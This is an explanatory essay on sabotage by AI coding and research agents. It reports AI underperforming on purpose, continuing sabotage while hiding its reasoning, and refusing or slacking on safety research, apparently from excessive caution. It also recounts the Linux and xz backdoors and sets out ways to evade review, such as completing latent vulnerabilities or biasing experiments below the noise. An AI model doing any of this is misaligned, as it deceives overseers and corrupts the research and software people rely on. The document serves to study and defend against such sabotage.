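An excuse that is believable once becomes doubtful by the seventh time. A saboteur who needs several flaws, or who keeps trying after reviewers catch the first few, would therefore face a growing risk of suspicion. The probability of sabotage after seven flaws depends heavily on the starting odds, which nobody knows for AI agents. If those odds were 1 to 100,000, the probability would still be only about 2%.

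This calculation has a more serious problem when applied to an agent that writes thousands of commits, because it counts flaws but ignores clean commits. Suppose an honest agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of its commits, while a saboteur produces one in 3%. Every clean commit is then slight evidence of honesty. Starting from the same odds of 1 to 1,000, seven flaws in 100 commits would put the probability of sabotage at about 25%. In 1,000 commits, an honest agent would make about ten mistakes, so seven should reduce suspicion. A company that kept a running count of flaws would eventually accuse every busy agent. A careful saboteur also wouldn't triple the number of flaws, and two deliberate flaws among ten honest mistakes would barely affect the total.

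An agent's mistakes aren't independent either. If a model misunderstands how a library handles dates, it may repeat the error wherever dates occur, and so may every other copy of the model. Human developers also repeat mistakes. In Exponent CMS, 205 commits contributed to a single SQL injection vulnerability. An investigator learns little more from seven repeats of one misunderstanding than from the first, so the probability of sabotage would stay near 0.3%.

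But flaws that work together can be stronger evidence than the simple calculation implies. Emmanuel Colbus won in 2007 with an encryption program that combined several mistakes. A wrongly declared clock function overwrote a debugging switch, and in about one run in 256 a message containing the secret key ended up in the encrypted file. The program then added random data, which hid the message. Any one of these faults could be an accident, but honest mistakes would be much less likely to combine in a way that both leaked the key and concealed the leak. An investigator who finds seven flaws should therefore check whether they all weaken the same protection, which would be more worrying than seven unrelated faults.

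Whether a bug looks innocent also depends on the author's ability. A runner-up entry in 2009 contained two bugs, and Craver thought its clumsy style made them look like a beginner's work. The same bugs would be harder to excuse in an agent that normally writes expert code. A company can estimate how likely an honest mistake is by giving the same task many times to another model that it trusts. If that model makes the mistake in one attempt out of three, the mistake is weak evidence of intent, but if it never does so in 1,000 attempts, the mistake is harder to explain as an accident. The two models may differ in their honest mistakes, however, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of what an honest version of the agent would have done.

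## Sabotage of open-source projects by people: Linux and xz

Contest entrants only had to deceive judges, while a real saboteur has to get harmful code into software that other people control. Open-source projects keep most of their code and discussions public, so outsiders can follow three such attempts almost day by day. Two targeted the Linux kernel and one targeted xz.

### The mirror copy of 2003

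In 2003, Linux developers kept the master copy of the kernel in a version-control program called BitKeeper. Some developers disliked BitKeeper, so its maker, BitMover, also published a mirror of the code in another program, CVS. New code was supposed to reach the mirror only through the master copy, after the usual approval.

On 5 November, BitMover's founder, Larry McVoy, told the kernel mailing list that somebody had changed the mirror directly. In *BK2CVS problem*, McVoy (2003) wrote that the author was listed in the log as "davem". This pointed to the kernel developer David Miller, but Linux Today's *KernelTrap* reported that he had nothing to do with it.

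The intruder had added two lines to wait4, a function that programs use to wait for something to happen. Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013) explains that the lines appeared to return an error if a program called wait4 with a forbidden combination of options while its user ID was zero. User ID zero belongs to "root", the administrator, who can do anything on the computer. In C, two equals signs compare values, while a single one changes a value. The intruder had typed only one, so the line made the program root instead of checking whether it was. Any program could then take over the computer by calling wait4 with the forbidden combination, which no ordinary program would use.

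The intruder bypassed the approval process, so nobody reviewed the change, and put the whole backdoor in one edit to one file. A routine comparison exposed the change when one file on the public server didn't match BitMover's own copy. McVoy explained that evening that BitMover prepared the mirror on its own machine, copied it to the public server, and then compared checksums (short codes calculated from a file's contents) for the two copies.

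The comparison required no understanding of the code, and McVoy had replaced the file without seeing what the two lines did. When other readers of the list asked whether the lines were a backdoor, McVoy agreed and replied, "Good eyes, I missed that." Freedom to Tinker gives a different account, in which McVoy noticed that the change had no link to a record of its approval. McVoy's messages from that day are better evidence, but in both accounts the way the code had arrived exposed the change.

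The two lines by themselves could pass for a typing mistake, since C programmers often confuse the two operators, but the break-in and the false name are much harder to explain as accidents. The check worked only because BitMover had a clean original for comparison. If the same lines had entered the master copy as an ordinary contribution, both copies would have matched, and only a reviewer could have stopped them.

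### The "hypocrite commits" of 2020

Kangjie Lu and the doctoral student Qiushi Wu, both at the University of Minnesota, wanted to know how well Linux kernel reviewers would handle deliberately flawed contributions. Contributors to Linux email their proposed commits, called patches, to public mailing lists, where the maintainers of each part of the kernel review them. In August 2020, Wu and Lu sent patches they called "hypocrite commits" under false names, without telling the maintainers about the experiment.

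The method relied on what Wu and Lu (2020), in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, call an "immature vulnerability", a flaw that would be real if one more condition were met. Suppose some code reads a piece of memory near the end of a task but never releases it, so the program gradually takes up more memory than it needs. A patch that releases the memory fixes this minor bug. But if the patch releases it before the final read, the program will read memory that may by then contain something else, possibly data chosen by an attacker. The diff shows a sensible repair to a real bug, while the read that makes it dangerous is in older code that the patch doesn't touch.

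The shop's spreadsheet page was dangerous for a similar reason. Here, though, honest programmers wrote the older code and the saboteur adds only one commit, so this isn't cross-commit sabotage. It may be easier than cross-commit sabotage, because someone else has already done the first half of the work.

The main account of what happened next is *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021), by the Technical Advisory Board of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports Linux. The board, which consists mostly of kernel developers, found four patches from the study, plus a fifth that Wu and Lu said they had sent from one of the false accounts by accident.

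A maintainer accepted one of the four patches, but it was valid because the researchers had misunderstood how that part of the kernel worked. The other three contained planted flaws, and maintainers rejected all of them. They recognised one as a near copy of a patch that somebody else had submitted in 2019, which maintainers had accepted and later removed because it caused the same kind of flaw. Reviewers of the other two objected to different mistakes and missed the planted flaws, according to the University of Minnesota's *A Full Disclosure of the Case Study of the “Hypocrite Commits” Paper* (2021).

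The board concluded that review had worked as intended, since no invalid patch got in. That seems generous, because a real saboteur could have corrected the mistakes that reviewers pointed out and tried again, and nobody knows whether the planted flaws would have passed a second review. The report is also not neutral, because one of the board's ten members was Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer who had a leading part in the dispute.

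Wu and Lu had overstated their results too. In December 2020 they described revealing each flaw as soon as a maintainer approved the patch, but the emails published the following April show no maintainer approving a flawed one. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference that had accepted their paper, re-examined it after the dispute. It called the paper's description of the patches ambiguous and in places misleading, and found the evidence for the main claims unconvincing (IEEE S&P, 2021). Three flawed patches are too few to show how often such flaws get past review. The 2019 patch may be more useful evidence, since it was apparently an honest mistake and maintainers accepted it.

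### Rereading 435 commits

The affair escalated in April 2021, when Aditya Pakki, another member of the research group, sent the kernel more faulty patches. Pakki blamed a new bug-finding tool, and the university maintains that this was a separate project carried out in good faith, but Kroah-Hartman didn't believe it. *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021) reports that he told maintainers to reject the university's patches by default and prepared to remove 190 of its earlier commits. Another maintainer, Guenter Roeck, wrote that the episode had made him less willing to accept small fixes from strangers. The maintainers could no longer tell the group's poor work from sabotage.

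Kernel developers then reread everything they could trace to the group.

| Result of the re-review | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| To be removed and replaced where necessary | 39 |
| Faulty, but already fixed or removed | 25 |
| No longer relevant, because the code was gone | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Faulty, removed at the author's request | 1 |
| **Total** | **435** |

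The 39 include the valid patch from the study, which the board wanted removed because its sender had used a false name. That leaves 64 faulty commits, about 15% of the total. The board linked none of the 64 to the "hypocrite commits" study, so they appear to have been honest mistakes. Eighty percent of the submissions were correct, although Kroah-Hartman had at first suggested that they were "almost universally wrong".

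Reviewers had originally accepted all 64 faulty commits, and 38 still needed repair when the re-review began. The group had sent most of its patches between 2018 and 2020, so many of these mistakes had probably been in the kernel for more than a year. Developers who reread a contributor's past work can therefore find flaws that the original reviewers missed. But nobody planted known flaws to test the re-review, so there is no way to tell how many the developers missed. They also judged each commit separately, so they might have passed two commits that were harmful only in combination.

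The board thanked 85 developers by name for helping. The work came to roughly five commits per person and took about two weeks, from Kroah-Hartman's complaint on 20 April to the report on 5 May. No one recorded the hours. The deception that prompted this work consisted of four patches, and the three with planted flaws changed fewer than five lines each.

### The dispute over consent

Wu and Lu argued that they had studied a process, not people. They said they had collected no personal data, had kept the patches short to save maintainers' time, and had let no flawed code into Linux. The university's ethics board agreed that this was not research on humans, although the researchers consulted it only after the experiment. In the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the researchers apologised and said they hadn't asked permission because the maintainers would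 then have been watching for the patches.

The maintainers complained mainly that the experiment had wasted their time and goodwill. One of them had patiently explained to an apparent beginner how to improve a patch that the sender knew was bad. IEEE S&P found that the university's ethics board had received too little detail about the experiment, and thought that a test on a simulated project would have been at least as informative and much less risky. The conference's own reviewers had rated the paper among the top 5% of submissions, and only one of the four had mentioned ethics, briefly.

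Some observers thought the outrage had gone too far. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader compared the study to the fake phishing emails that companies send to test their staff without warning. Another replied that somebody senior authorises those tests first. The reply seems the better argument, and it also addresses the researchers' practical worry, because a few leading maintainers could have approved the study without alerting the reviewers. In their letter withdrawing the paper, Wu and Lu (2021) accepted that they should have approached the community's leaders beforehand.

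### How Jia Tan came to run xz

The attack on xz developed much more slowly. Lasse Collin had led the design of the xz file format in the 2000s and maintained the software as an unpaid hobby. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021, when somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch containing settings for code editors. Jia Tan then sent more patches, which still look fine in hindsight.

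From April 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to hand the project over. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might take on a larger role. The complainers' email addresses have not been found anywhere else on the internet, so these people were probably invented to pressure him. Jia Tan could merge commits directly by the end of 2022 and first published a release of xz in March 2023.

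O'Reilly's *Attacking Supply Chains at the Source* points out that most such attacks try to get bad code past a maintainer, whereas the xz attack installed a corrupt maintainer. The saboteur was then the person best placed to review changes to xz.

### Where the parts of the backdoor were

The backdoor, listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2024-3094, depended on things in several different places.

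| Part | Where it was | Date | What it looked like |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to choose between versions of a function at start-up | Commits in xz | June 2023 | A speed improvement |
| An instruction to leave that feature out of automated testing | Settings in Google's OSS-Fuzz project | July 2023 | A fix for incompatible tools |
| The harmful code, in disguised form | Test files in xz | February 2024 | Compressed sample data |
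| A script that extracted the code and added it to the program | The release archive only | February 2024 | A standard build file |
| A link between xz and the ssh server | Changes by Linux distributions | Already in place | Support for another program |

The last part, the link between the ssh server and xz, was other people's honest work. The ssh server, which lets people log in to a computer remotely, doesn't use xz itself. But distributions such as Debian and Fedora, which package Linux with other software, had modified the server to work with systemd, a program that manages background services. Systemd's library loaded liblzma, xz's library.

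When a distribution built its xz package from the release archive, the altered script extracted the hidden code from the test files and put it into liblzma. The ssh server loaded liblzma as it started. The new start-up feature let the hidden code run early and replace a function that the server uses to check login keys. Anyone who held a certain secret key could then run commands on the computer without logging in.

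The start-up feature came from "Hans Jansen", another name with no history elsewhere. Collin reviewed it and reworked part of it. Cox concedes that the feature could have been an innocent improvement, and that the change to OSS-Fuzz, a service that runs fuzzers on open-source programs, may also have been harmless on its own. Anyone looking at the OSS-Fuzz settings would have seen Jia Tan's explanation that the feature clashed with a tool for finding memory errors, but nothing about ssh.

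The test files were unreadable in a diff, but this seemed normal. Long before Jia Tan arrived, the project's notes had explained that many test files were made by hand and had no more readable source. Freund (2024) reports in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that no test in version 5.6.0 used the new files, so a careful reviewer could still have found a clue.

The altered script was never in the Git repository. It was in the release archive, which Jia Tan prepared, and publishing that archive on 24 February 2024 completed the sabotage. Release archives often contain build files that the repository lacks, so an additional one didn't look odd. The archive contained everything Jia Tan had added to xz, so one person could have found nearly the whole backdoor there. But people review commits rather than release archives, and even somebody who read every xz commit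 together would have missed the script that made the other parts dangerous. Comparing the archive with the repository, or rebuilding the library from the repository as supporters of reproducible builds recommend, could have shown a difference that needed explaining.

Four days later, a commit introduced a typo into a program that the xz build uses to check whether a Linux security feature is available. The program could no longer run, so the build always treated the feature as missing. The records list Collin as the committer, and Cox thinks he probably overlooked the error. The typo's purpose remains unclear, but like the 2003 attempt, it relied on readers missing a tiny mistake.

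### Half a second

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was using a test version of Debian when he noticed that ssh logins were using a lot of processor time. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that detects mistakes in how programs use memory. Freund, who says he is not a security researcher, traced the slow logins to a new version of liblzma, part of xz, with which a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He first assumed that someone had tampered with Debian's package, then found the backdoor in xz's own release. He published his findings on 29 March 2024.

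The delay came mostly from the hidden code searching tables in memory for the functions it needed. If that search had been quicker, Freund might never have investigated. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) describes the discovery as more or less accidental, and puts it weeks before the backdoor would have entered the main versions of Debian and Red Hat Linux. The backdoor had already reached a test version of Fedora.

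Other people had seen warning signs earlier, when Red Hat's distributions began to show Valgrind errors on 4 March. Jia Tan responded within days with a supposed fix, which Cox describes as a misdirection. The real fix came a day later, when Jia Tan replaced the two test files that contained the hidden code and said that the new versions would be easier to reproduce. In August 2020, Kroah-Hartman had told Wu that he trusts kernel contributors because they will be around to fix their mistakes, not because they are always right. Jia Tan would have passed that test, since fixing the errors promptly made Jia Tan look responsible while also helping to hide the backdoor.

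Routine maintenance nearly spoiled the attack. On 29 February, a developer proposed that systemd's library should stop loading liblzma automatically, as part of a general effort to reduce its dependencies. Systemd's maintainers merged the change on 5 March. Nobody involved seems to have known about the backdoor, but it would have lost its route into the ssh server once distributions adopted the change.

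### What would be different for an AI agent

Jia Tan needed more than a year of useful work to gain the right to merge commits, and more than two years to plant the backdoor. A company's coding agent gets much of that access on its first day. Jia Tan did useful work as cover. An agent is assigned such work anyway, so a long record of good commits is weak evidence about its intentions. Waiting may also be easier for an agent than for a person, who has to spend years on a plan that can fail because someone notices a slow login.

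But waiting is useful only to a saboteur who remembers the plan. In February 2024, whoever was behind Jia Tan knew what "Hans Jansen" had added the previous June. Many agents start each task with no memory of earlier ones. To carry out a similar plan, such an agent would have to leave itself notes, which somebody might find, or recognise its own unfinished work when it next read the code. The Minnesota study suggests that an agent could instead look for an immature vulnerability already in the code, which it would need only one commit to complete. Wu and Lu recommended building tools to find such vulnerabilities, and defenders could then repair them before an agent or anyone else used them.

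The attack on xz relied on invented people who supported one another, and in a 2026 test an AI agent tried using fake accounts on a real project's maintainer. But inside a company, agents normally use accounts that the company controls, which makes inventing a colleague harder. The company may still create a similar problem if it lets one copy of a model approve another copy's commits. The two accounts would look independent, but both copies might share the same bad goal or overlook the same flaw.

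If a company came to distrust its agent, it would struggle to review all the code. Rereading 435 commits from Minnesota took 85 developers about 15 days. At that rate, 10,000 commits would take them nearly a year, and a widely used agent could produce that many far faster. Freund was able to trace a slow login to a single library, but a company with only a general suspicion would have to guess where to start reading.

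## Sabotaging research through small choices in code

Research sabotage means deliberately making an experiment give a wrong or useless result. The xz backdoor would have let somebody into other people's computers, but an agent that runs experiments could do serious damage without creating a way in for anyone to exploit later. The sabotaged program runs without errors, so there may be no crash or slow login to make anyone curious. The damage is a false belief, such as "this safety method doesn't work", or weeks of lost time.

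The best-known human case was probably less subtle. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, fired an intern who had allegedly "maliciously interfered" with the training of its AI models (Fortune, 2024). It then sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million (Insurance Journal, 2024). A team is likely to notice when its training runs keep failing, but it has less reason to question an experiment that finishes normally and gives a believable result.

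### Ordinary choices that can bend a result

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new filter, method A, catches more of the dangerous requests sent to a chatbot than its current filter, method B. An agent writes the code for the comparison, which involves many small decisions. Some of them appear in a diff as a single changed number.

A coding agent must decide which data to use. Removing duplicates or requests in rare languages is normal cleaning, but removing the rare languages hurts a model that is unusually good at them. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives an example from economics. An agent studying how a minimum wage affects jobs could reasonably look at either teenagers or adults. But if it checks both groups and reports only the one with the larger effect, the result of the usual statistical test is misleading.

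The agent also chooses the settings of the baseline, the existing method that a new one has to beat. Nobody can try every setting, so someone has to decide when to stop tuning. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) describes a series of published improvements that researchers credited to new network designs but that came from better tuning. With equal tuning, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) warns that researchers acting in good faith can easily put a baseline at a disadvantage without knowing it.

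The choice of metric can make the same data sound quite different. For example, Soualhi and Suleiman found that agents' pull requests had 63.7% lower odds of getting an outside review, which amounts to a probability only about 23% lower. Odds and probabilities are both standard ways to compare two groups.

Finally, somebody has to choose when to stop training and compare two methods. Stopping halfway saves money, and is sometimes all a laboratory can afford. However, Wen and Hall (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that the ranking of two optimizers (the algorithms that adjust a model during training) can reverse before training ends.

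These choices are defensible because they often have no single right answer. In one well-known study, 29 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether football referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated the exercise with AI agents, running 4,946 analyses on three datasets. At the extremes, prompts told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and told others to hunt for support. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Excluding the third of analyses that an AI auditor judged invalid narrowed the gap but didn't close it. So an agent with a preferred answer can often reach it through steps that a competent auditor would accept.

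### Three choices of 0.8 points

Suppose A truly catches 2.0 percentage points more dangerous requests than B, and the experiment measures the difference with a standard error of 1.0 point. If the laboratory repeated the experiment many times, about two-thirds of the results would fall between 1.0 and 3.0 points. Suppose also that three separate commits each change one of the choices above, and each change lowers A's measured rate by 0.8 points.

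| Choices that hurt A | A's average measured lead | Chance that B comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2.0 | 2% |
| One | +1.2 | 12% |
| Two | +0.4 | 34% |
| Three | −0.4 | 66% |

Each shift is smaller than the noise, so a reviewer who compared the results before and after any one commit would have no reason for alarm. The shifts add up to 2.4 points, enough to put B ahead of A by 0.4. That lead is far too small to prove that B is better, but a team deciding whether to pay for a switch to A would probably stay with B. The sabotage cuts the chance that the experiment gives A a statistically significant lead from about 50% to about 1%.

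The harm is gradual, as with the shop's slow pages, but a reviewer who suspects one of the choices could run the experiment with and without it. If the random errors are independent, it takes about 13 runs of each version before a shift of 0.8 points is twice its own standard error. Undoing all three choices at once shifts the result by 2.4 points, which takes only two runs of each version to detect by the same standard, because the number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the shift. However, the reviewer would have to know which three choices to undo, out of perhaps dozens.

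The direction of the choices is some evidence of intent. If an honest agent's choices were as likely to help A as to hurt it, all three would hurt A one time in eight. Researchers also tend to want their new method to win, so their errors usually favor it. A run of choices that all hurt the new method would therefore be slightly more unusual, but it would not come close to proving intent.

### What tests have found

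*CTRL-ALT-DECEIT* (Ward and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) was an early test of AI agents. It added sabotage tasks, such as putting a backdoor in a model or making it fail on new data, to MLE-Bench, a collection of realistic machine-learning tasks. The frontier agents of the time made "meaningful progress" on the sabotage tasks. They could also deliberately hit a chosen score below their best.

The AI models that monitored the agents were good at spotting sabotage in code, and combining several verdicts worked well. They were worse at detecting deliberate underperformance, probably because such work may contain no errors for a monitor to point to. Ward and colleagues concluded that monitoring might not be reliable enough where the stakes are high. The tests measured what agents could do when a task called for sabotage, so they don't show that agents would choose it.

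In November 2026, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested research sabotage more directly by having a human expert play a hostile AI. The expert investigated ten new questions in AI safety honestly, then investigated nine of them again with the aim of reaching a wrong main conclusion. This produced 10 honest projects and 12 sabotaged ones, which contained 33 planted flaws in total.

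Twenty-five auditors then examined the projects one at a time, with 90 minutes of active work allowed for each. They had the final report, the code and a log of file changes and commands, and they could use AI assistants and rerun experiments with no limit on computing. They were more suspicious of a sabotaged project than an honest one in only 59% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. They fully identified a planted flaw in 17% of the cases where they could have found it. For 16 of the 33 flaws, no auditor made even a partial identification.

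Finding one flaw did not lead auditors to the rest. In one project, four of five auditors fully identified one of three major flaws and the fifth partly identified it, but none found the other two. When sabotage consists of several small choices, a team that fixes the first problem it finds may wrongly conclude that the result is now sound.

AI auditors did somewhat better than human auditors. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the flaws and rated the sabotaged project as more suspicious in 73% of comparisons, although it couldn't run experiments. It is probably better than people at this task, but the small number of projects leaves that uncertain. Even when Shenoy and colleagues pooled every human and AI report, 13 flaws were not fully diagnosed.

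False alarms were also a serious problem, because honest research contains errors, dead ends and questionable decisions. Auditors put the chance of sabotage at 50% or more in 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged projects, but also in 17 of 49 audits of honest ones. If only 1% of a laboratory's projects were sabotaged, about 98 of every 100 accusations would be false at these rates. Surprising results were weak evidence of sabotage, since researchers who tried to predict the honest findings got only about 40% of the answers fully right.

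The expert had some advantages that an agent might lack, above all knowing the honest result before starting the sabotage. One person did all the sabotage, so the percentages may not apply to other saboteurs. But the expert had to attack every project, while a real saboteur could pick the easiest targets.

Another case from November 2026 involves lost time more than false results. OpenAI disclosed that its model GPT-6 Astra had been putting less work into safety research than into other tasks, without telling users. Its researchers prepared pairs of technically identical coding tasks, changing only the names, comments and documentation so that one looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and 16% in the other, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms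 on Safety Research Tasks*. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap. One project to evaluate sabotage by models stalled for days until the researcher switched to a different model.

*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that a gap of 5 points remained after OpenAI excluded open refusals. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI also excluded every run in which the model's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. The UK government's AI Security Institute likewise found no unprompted sabotage of safety research in the models it tested. Whether Astra's behaviour counts as sabotage depends on what the model was trying to do, which is hard to establish. Either way, a team could lose days, or wrongly conclude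 that a technique doesn't work when the agent barely tried it.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Scientists have long used preregistration to prevent biased analyses. They commit to their hypothesis, data rules, measure and statistical test before they collect any data. This means they can't keep trying analyses until one gives the result they want, as researchers did at Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell, which had to retract 18 papers.

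AI agents seem to need the same discipline. Gunsilius and colleagues gave four frontier agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, whereas a valid test would find one about 5% of the time. Specifying the whole analysis beforehand avoids this but removes the flexibility that makes agents useful.

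A plan is weaker protection if the agent writes it, because the agent can include the bad choices from the start. Somebody else should write the plan or at least review it. Even then, a plan has an advantage over ordinary code review, because it gathers in one document choices that might otherwise be spread across several commits, before anyone knows the results. Any later commit that departs from the plan needs an explanation.

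Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that preregistration works because the data don't exist yet, but anyone can run many versions of an experiment on a released language model and then "preregister" the one that worked. They propose committing to run the final experiment on the first suitable model released afterwards. In their tests, about 73% of the manipulated results failed to carry over to the next model. This helps when someone has tuned an experiment to one model's quirks, but it would probably do less against an unfairly tuned baseline, which could carry over to the next model.

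Researchers can also check for selection afterwards. Gunsilius and colleagues reset the agent and rerun it on random parts of the data to see whether it picks the same analysis more often when that analysis looks impressive. One model, GPT-6-Luna, reselected its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, even though it had explicitly tried to restrain its search. In simulations, correcting for this brought the rate of false findings close to the intended 5%. But the method corrects only for choices that depend on the results, so an agent that handicapped A whatever the data looked like would need a different check.

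### Replication from the written description

Running the same code again will usually give the same wrong answer, since the code contains the choices that distorted it. In an independent replication, somebody else writes new code from a written description. In the example, an honest replication would put A ahead about 98% of the time, which should at least prompt a closer look at the original.

If the description tells the replicator to use the original baseline settings and stop at the same point, the replication will repeat the sabotage. Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents the documented method of one team from the football study, and the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. This suggests that the undocumented choices hardly mattered there, but it can't show whether the documented ones were fair. To test that, some replicators should receive only the question and a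 description of the two methods, and make the other choices themselves.

Shenoy and colleagues suggest having a weaker AI repeat an experiment without seeing the original results, then use its own findings to audit the original. They didn't measure how well this would work or what it would cost. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) also presents agents as a way to replicate far more research than people can, but notes that agents struggle to work out details missing from a paper.

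Agents have so far had modest success at reproducing papers. The best agent in *RECLAIM* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41% of machine-learning papers when it had the code, data and trained models, but only 12% when it had no code. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) found that agents given social-science papers without their code could often match individual numbers but had trouble reliably reproducing whole tables and papers. Stronger models may do better, and inside a company the replicator can ask for missing details.

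Until then, a failed replication is weak evidence of sabotage. *RECLAIM* cites an earlier human effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers without the authors' code, a failure rate of 36%. If honest results fail at that rate, a failed replication would multiply the odds of sabotage by only about 2.7, even if sabotaged results never replicated. With an agent that fails on 88% of papers, it would multiply them by about 1.1. A replication that runs properly and gives the opposite answer is more informative than one that breaks down.

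Replicating every experiment would roughly double a laboratory's research costs, because a replication can take as much computing and work as the original. The usual answer to this objection is that only results that decisions depend on need checking. If one experiment in 50 is that important, replicating it twice adds about 4% to the total, assuming such experiments cost no more than average. Shenoy and colleagues make a similar argument for letting human auditors spend freely on computing, since people will audit only a very small share of projects.

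The reply is mostly right, but important experiments may be much larger than average. Repeating a big training run at a smaller scale is cheaper but can mislead. Wen and Hall found that the fastest optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned standard one on models with 0.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

Dropping a method is also a decision, though this is easy to overlook. A company will replicate a promising method before adopting it, but few people recheck a method that seems to have failed. Sabotage that makes a method look useless therefore produces the kind of result least likely to be replicated. A laboratory could address this by replicating a random sample of its negative results. If it replicated 5% of them, an agent that had sabotaged 20 would face a 64% chance that somebody repeated at least one.

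## What current models can do and what they have done

How much a company should spend on review and replication depends on how likely its agents are to sabotage anything. Sabotage causes harm only if an agent attempts it and the attempt succeeds. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, estimates these two risks separately, and sabotage evaluations make a similar split. In tests of ability, researchers tell a model to sabotage a task and measure how well it does. In tests of inclination, they give it an ordinary task with an opportunity for sabotage and check whether it takes the opportunity. A model can do well on the first kind of test and never misbehave on the second.

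Nearly all the main tests and incidents involve harm within a single task or pull request, so they provide only indirect evidence about sabotage spread across commits.

### Ability

Anthropic published an early test of code sabotage in October 2024. It gave its models ordinary programming tasks in existing codebases, with an extra instruction to insert a subtle error. A second model then rated how suspicious the finished code looked. Claude 3 Opus showed no ability at this and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in some cases, but both models are now long out of date.

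SHADE-Arena, a 2025 benchmark, used longer tasks. An agent scored only if it completed both a main task and a harmful side task without a monitor model flagging it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score at the time, 27%. Scores from different years are hard to compare because a later model could score lower just because the monitor had improved. CTRL-ALT-DECEIT, which tested agents on machine-learning work, also found partial success.

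Models have since become much better at the underlying programming. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview, released to a small group of customers in April 2026, as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days. Anthropic's staff use it for research, model training and security. In its report, Anthropic examines six ways a model might do serious damage, including putting backdoors in code to help future models with bad goals. Mythos Preview can't change who has access to what, but Anthropic concedes that it has the opportunity to do most of what the six pathways require, so limited permissions alone can't rule any of them out.

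A clean record is stronger evidence that a model has no harmful goals if the model is bad at hiding them. Anthropic argues that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 were not good enough at deception to hide such goals reliably across such heavy use, so somebody would have seen warning signs if the models had been pursuing them, and nobody did. Since each new model comes out of a similar process, this is also some evidence about the next one.

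Anthropic acknowledges two weaknesses in this argument. Mythos Preview was a bigger advance on Opus 4.6 than earlier models had been on their predecessors, so Anthropic gives the record of those models less weight than before. A model might also decide that getting caught was too risky, and act only in ways that would go unnoticed for many months. Anthropic considers this very unlikely for Opus 4.6 and earlier models, because it would expect to have seen some clumsier failures along the way. That seems fair for those models, but the argument gets weaker as models get better at hiding what they do, since Jia Tan's record also looked clean before the xz backdoor was discovered.

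### Inclination in tests

In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Kirk, Souly and colleagues had four versions of Claude act as research agents inside an AI company, one of the places where sabotage would matter most. The 297 scenarios varied the purpose and method of the research, and whether it threatened the tested model's own continued operation. In each one, the model had to carry out a whole task without human help. AI graders then searched the records for sabotage, and people checked what the graders flagged.

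None of the four models sabotaged anything on its own initiative. The few cases that graders flagged were grading mistakes. The two newest models hardly ever refused to help with safety research, whereas earlier models often had.

This is good news, but 297 scenarios are too few to rule out rare sabotage. A model that sabotaged 1% of such tasks at random would have about a 5% chance of completing all 297 without sabotaging any. Over 10,000 tasks, a 1% rate would mean about 100 acts of sabotage.

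A second test started from sabotage already under way. The researchers used a separate model to write realistic records of an agent beginning to undermine a research project. They cut each record off partway and presented it to the tested model as its own earlier work. The model could then report and correct the problem or continue the sabotage.

| Model | Sabotage on its own initiative | Continued sabotage under way | Output hid its reasoning, when it continued |
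|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 0% | 7% | 65% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 4% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0% | 3% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | No cases |

The last column covers cases where the earlier record contained reasoning about sabotage. In most of these, Mythos Preview reasoned privately about sabotage while presenting its work to the user as harmless. AISI doesn't know why it did this so much more often than the other models.

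The second of these tests comes closest to cross-commit sabotage, because the agent that makes the final commit might be finishing what another copy of the model began. But the tested models could read the earlier agent's reasoning, whereas an agent starting a new task in a real company would often see only the code.

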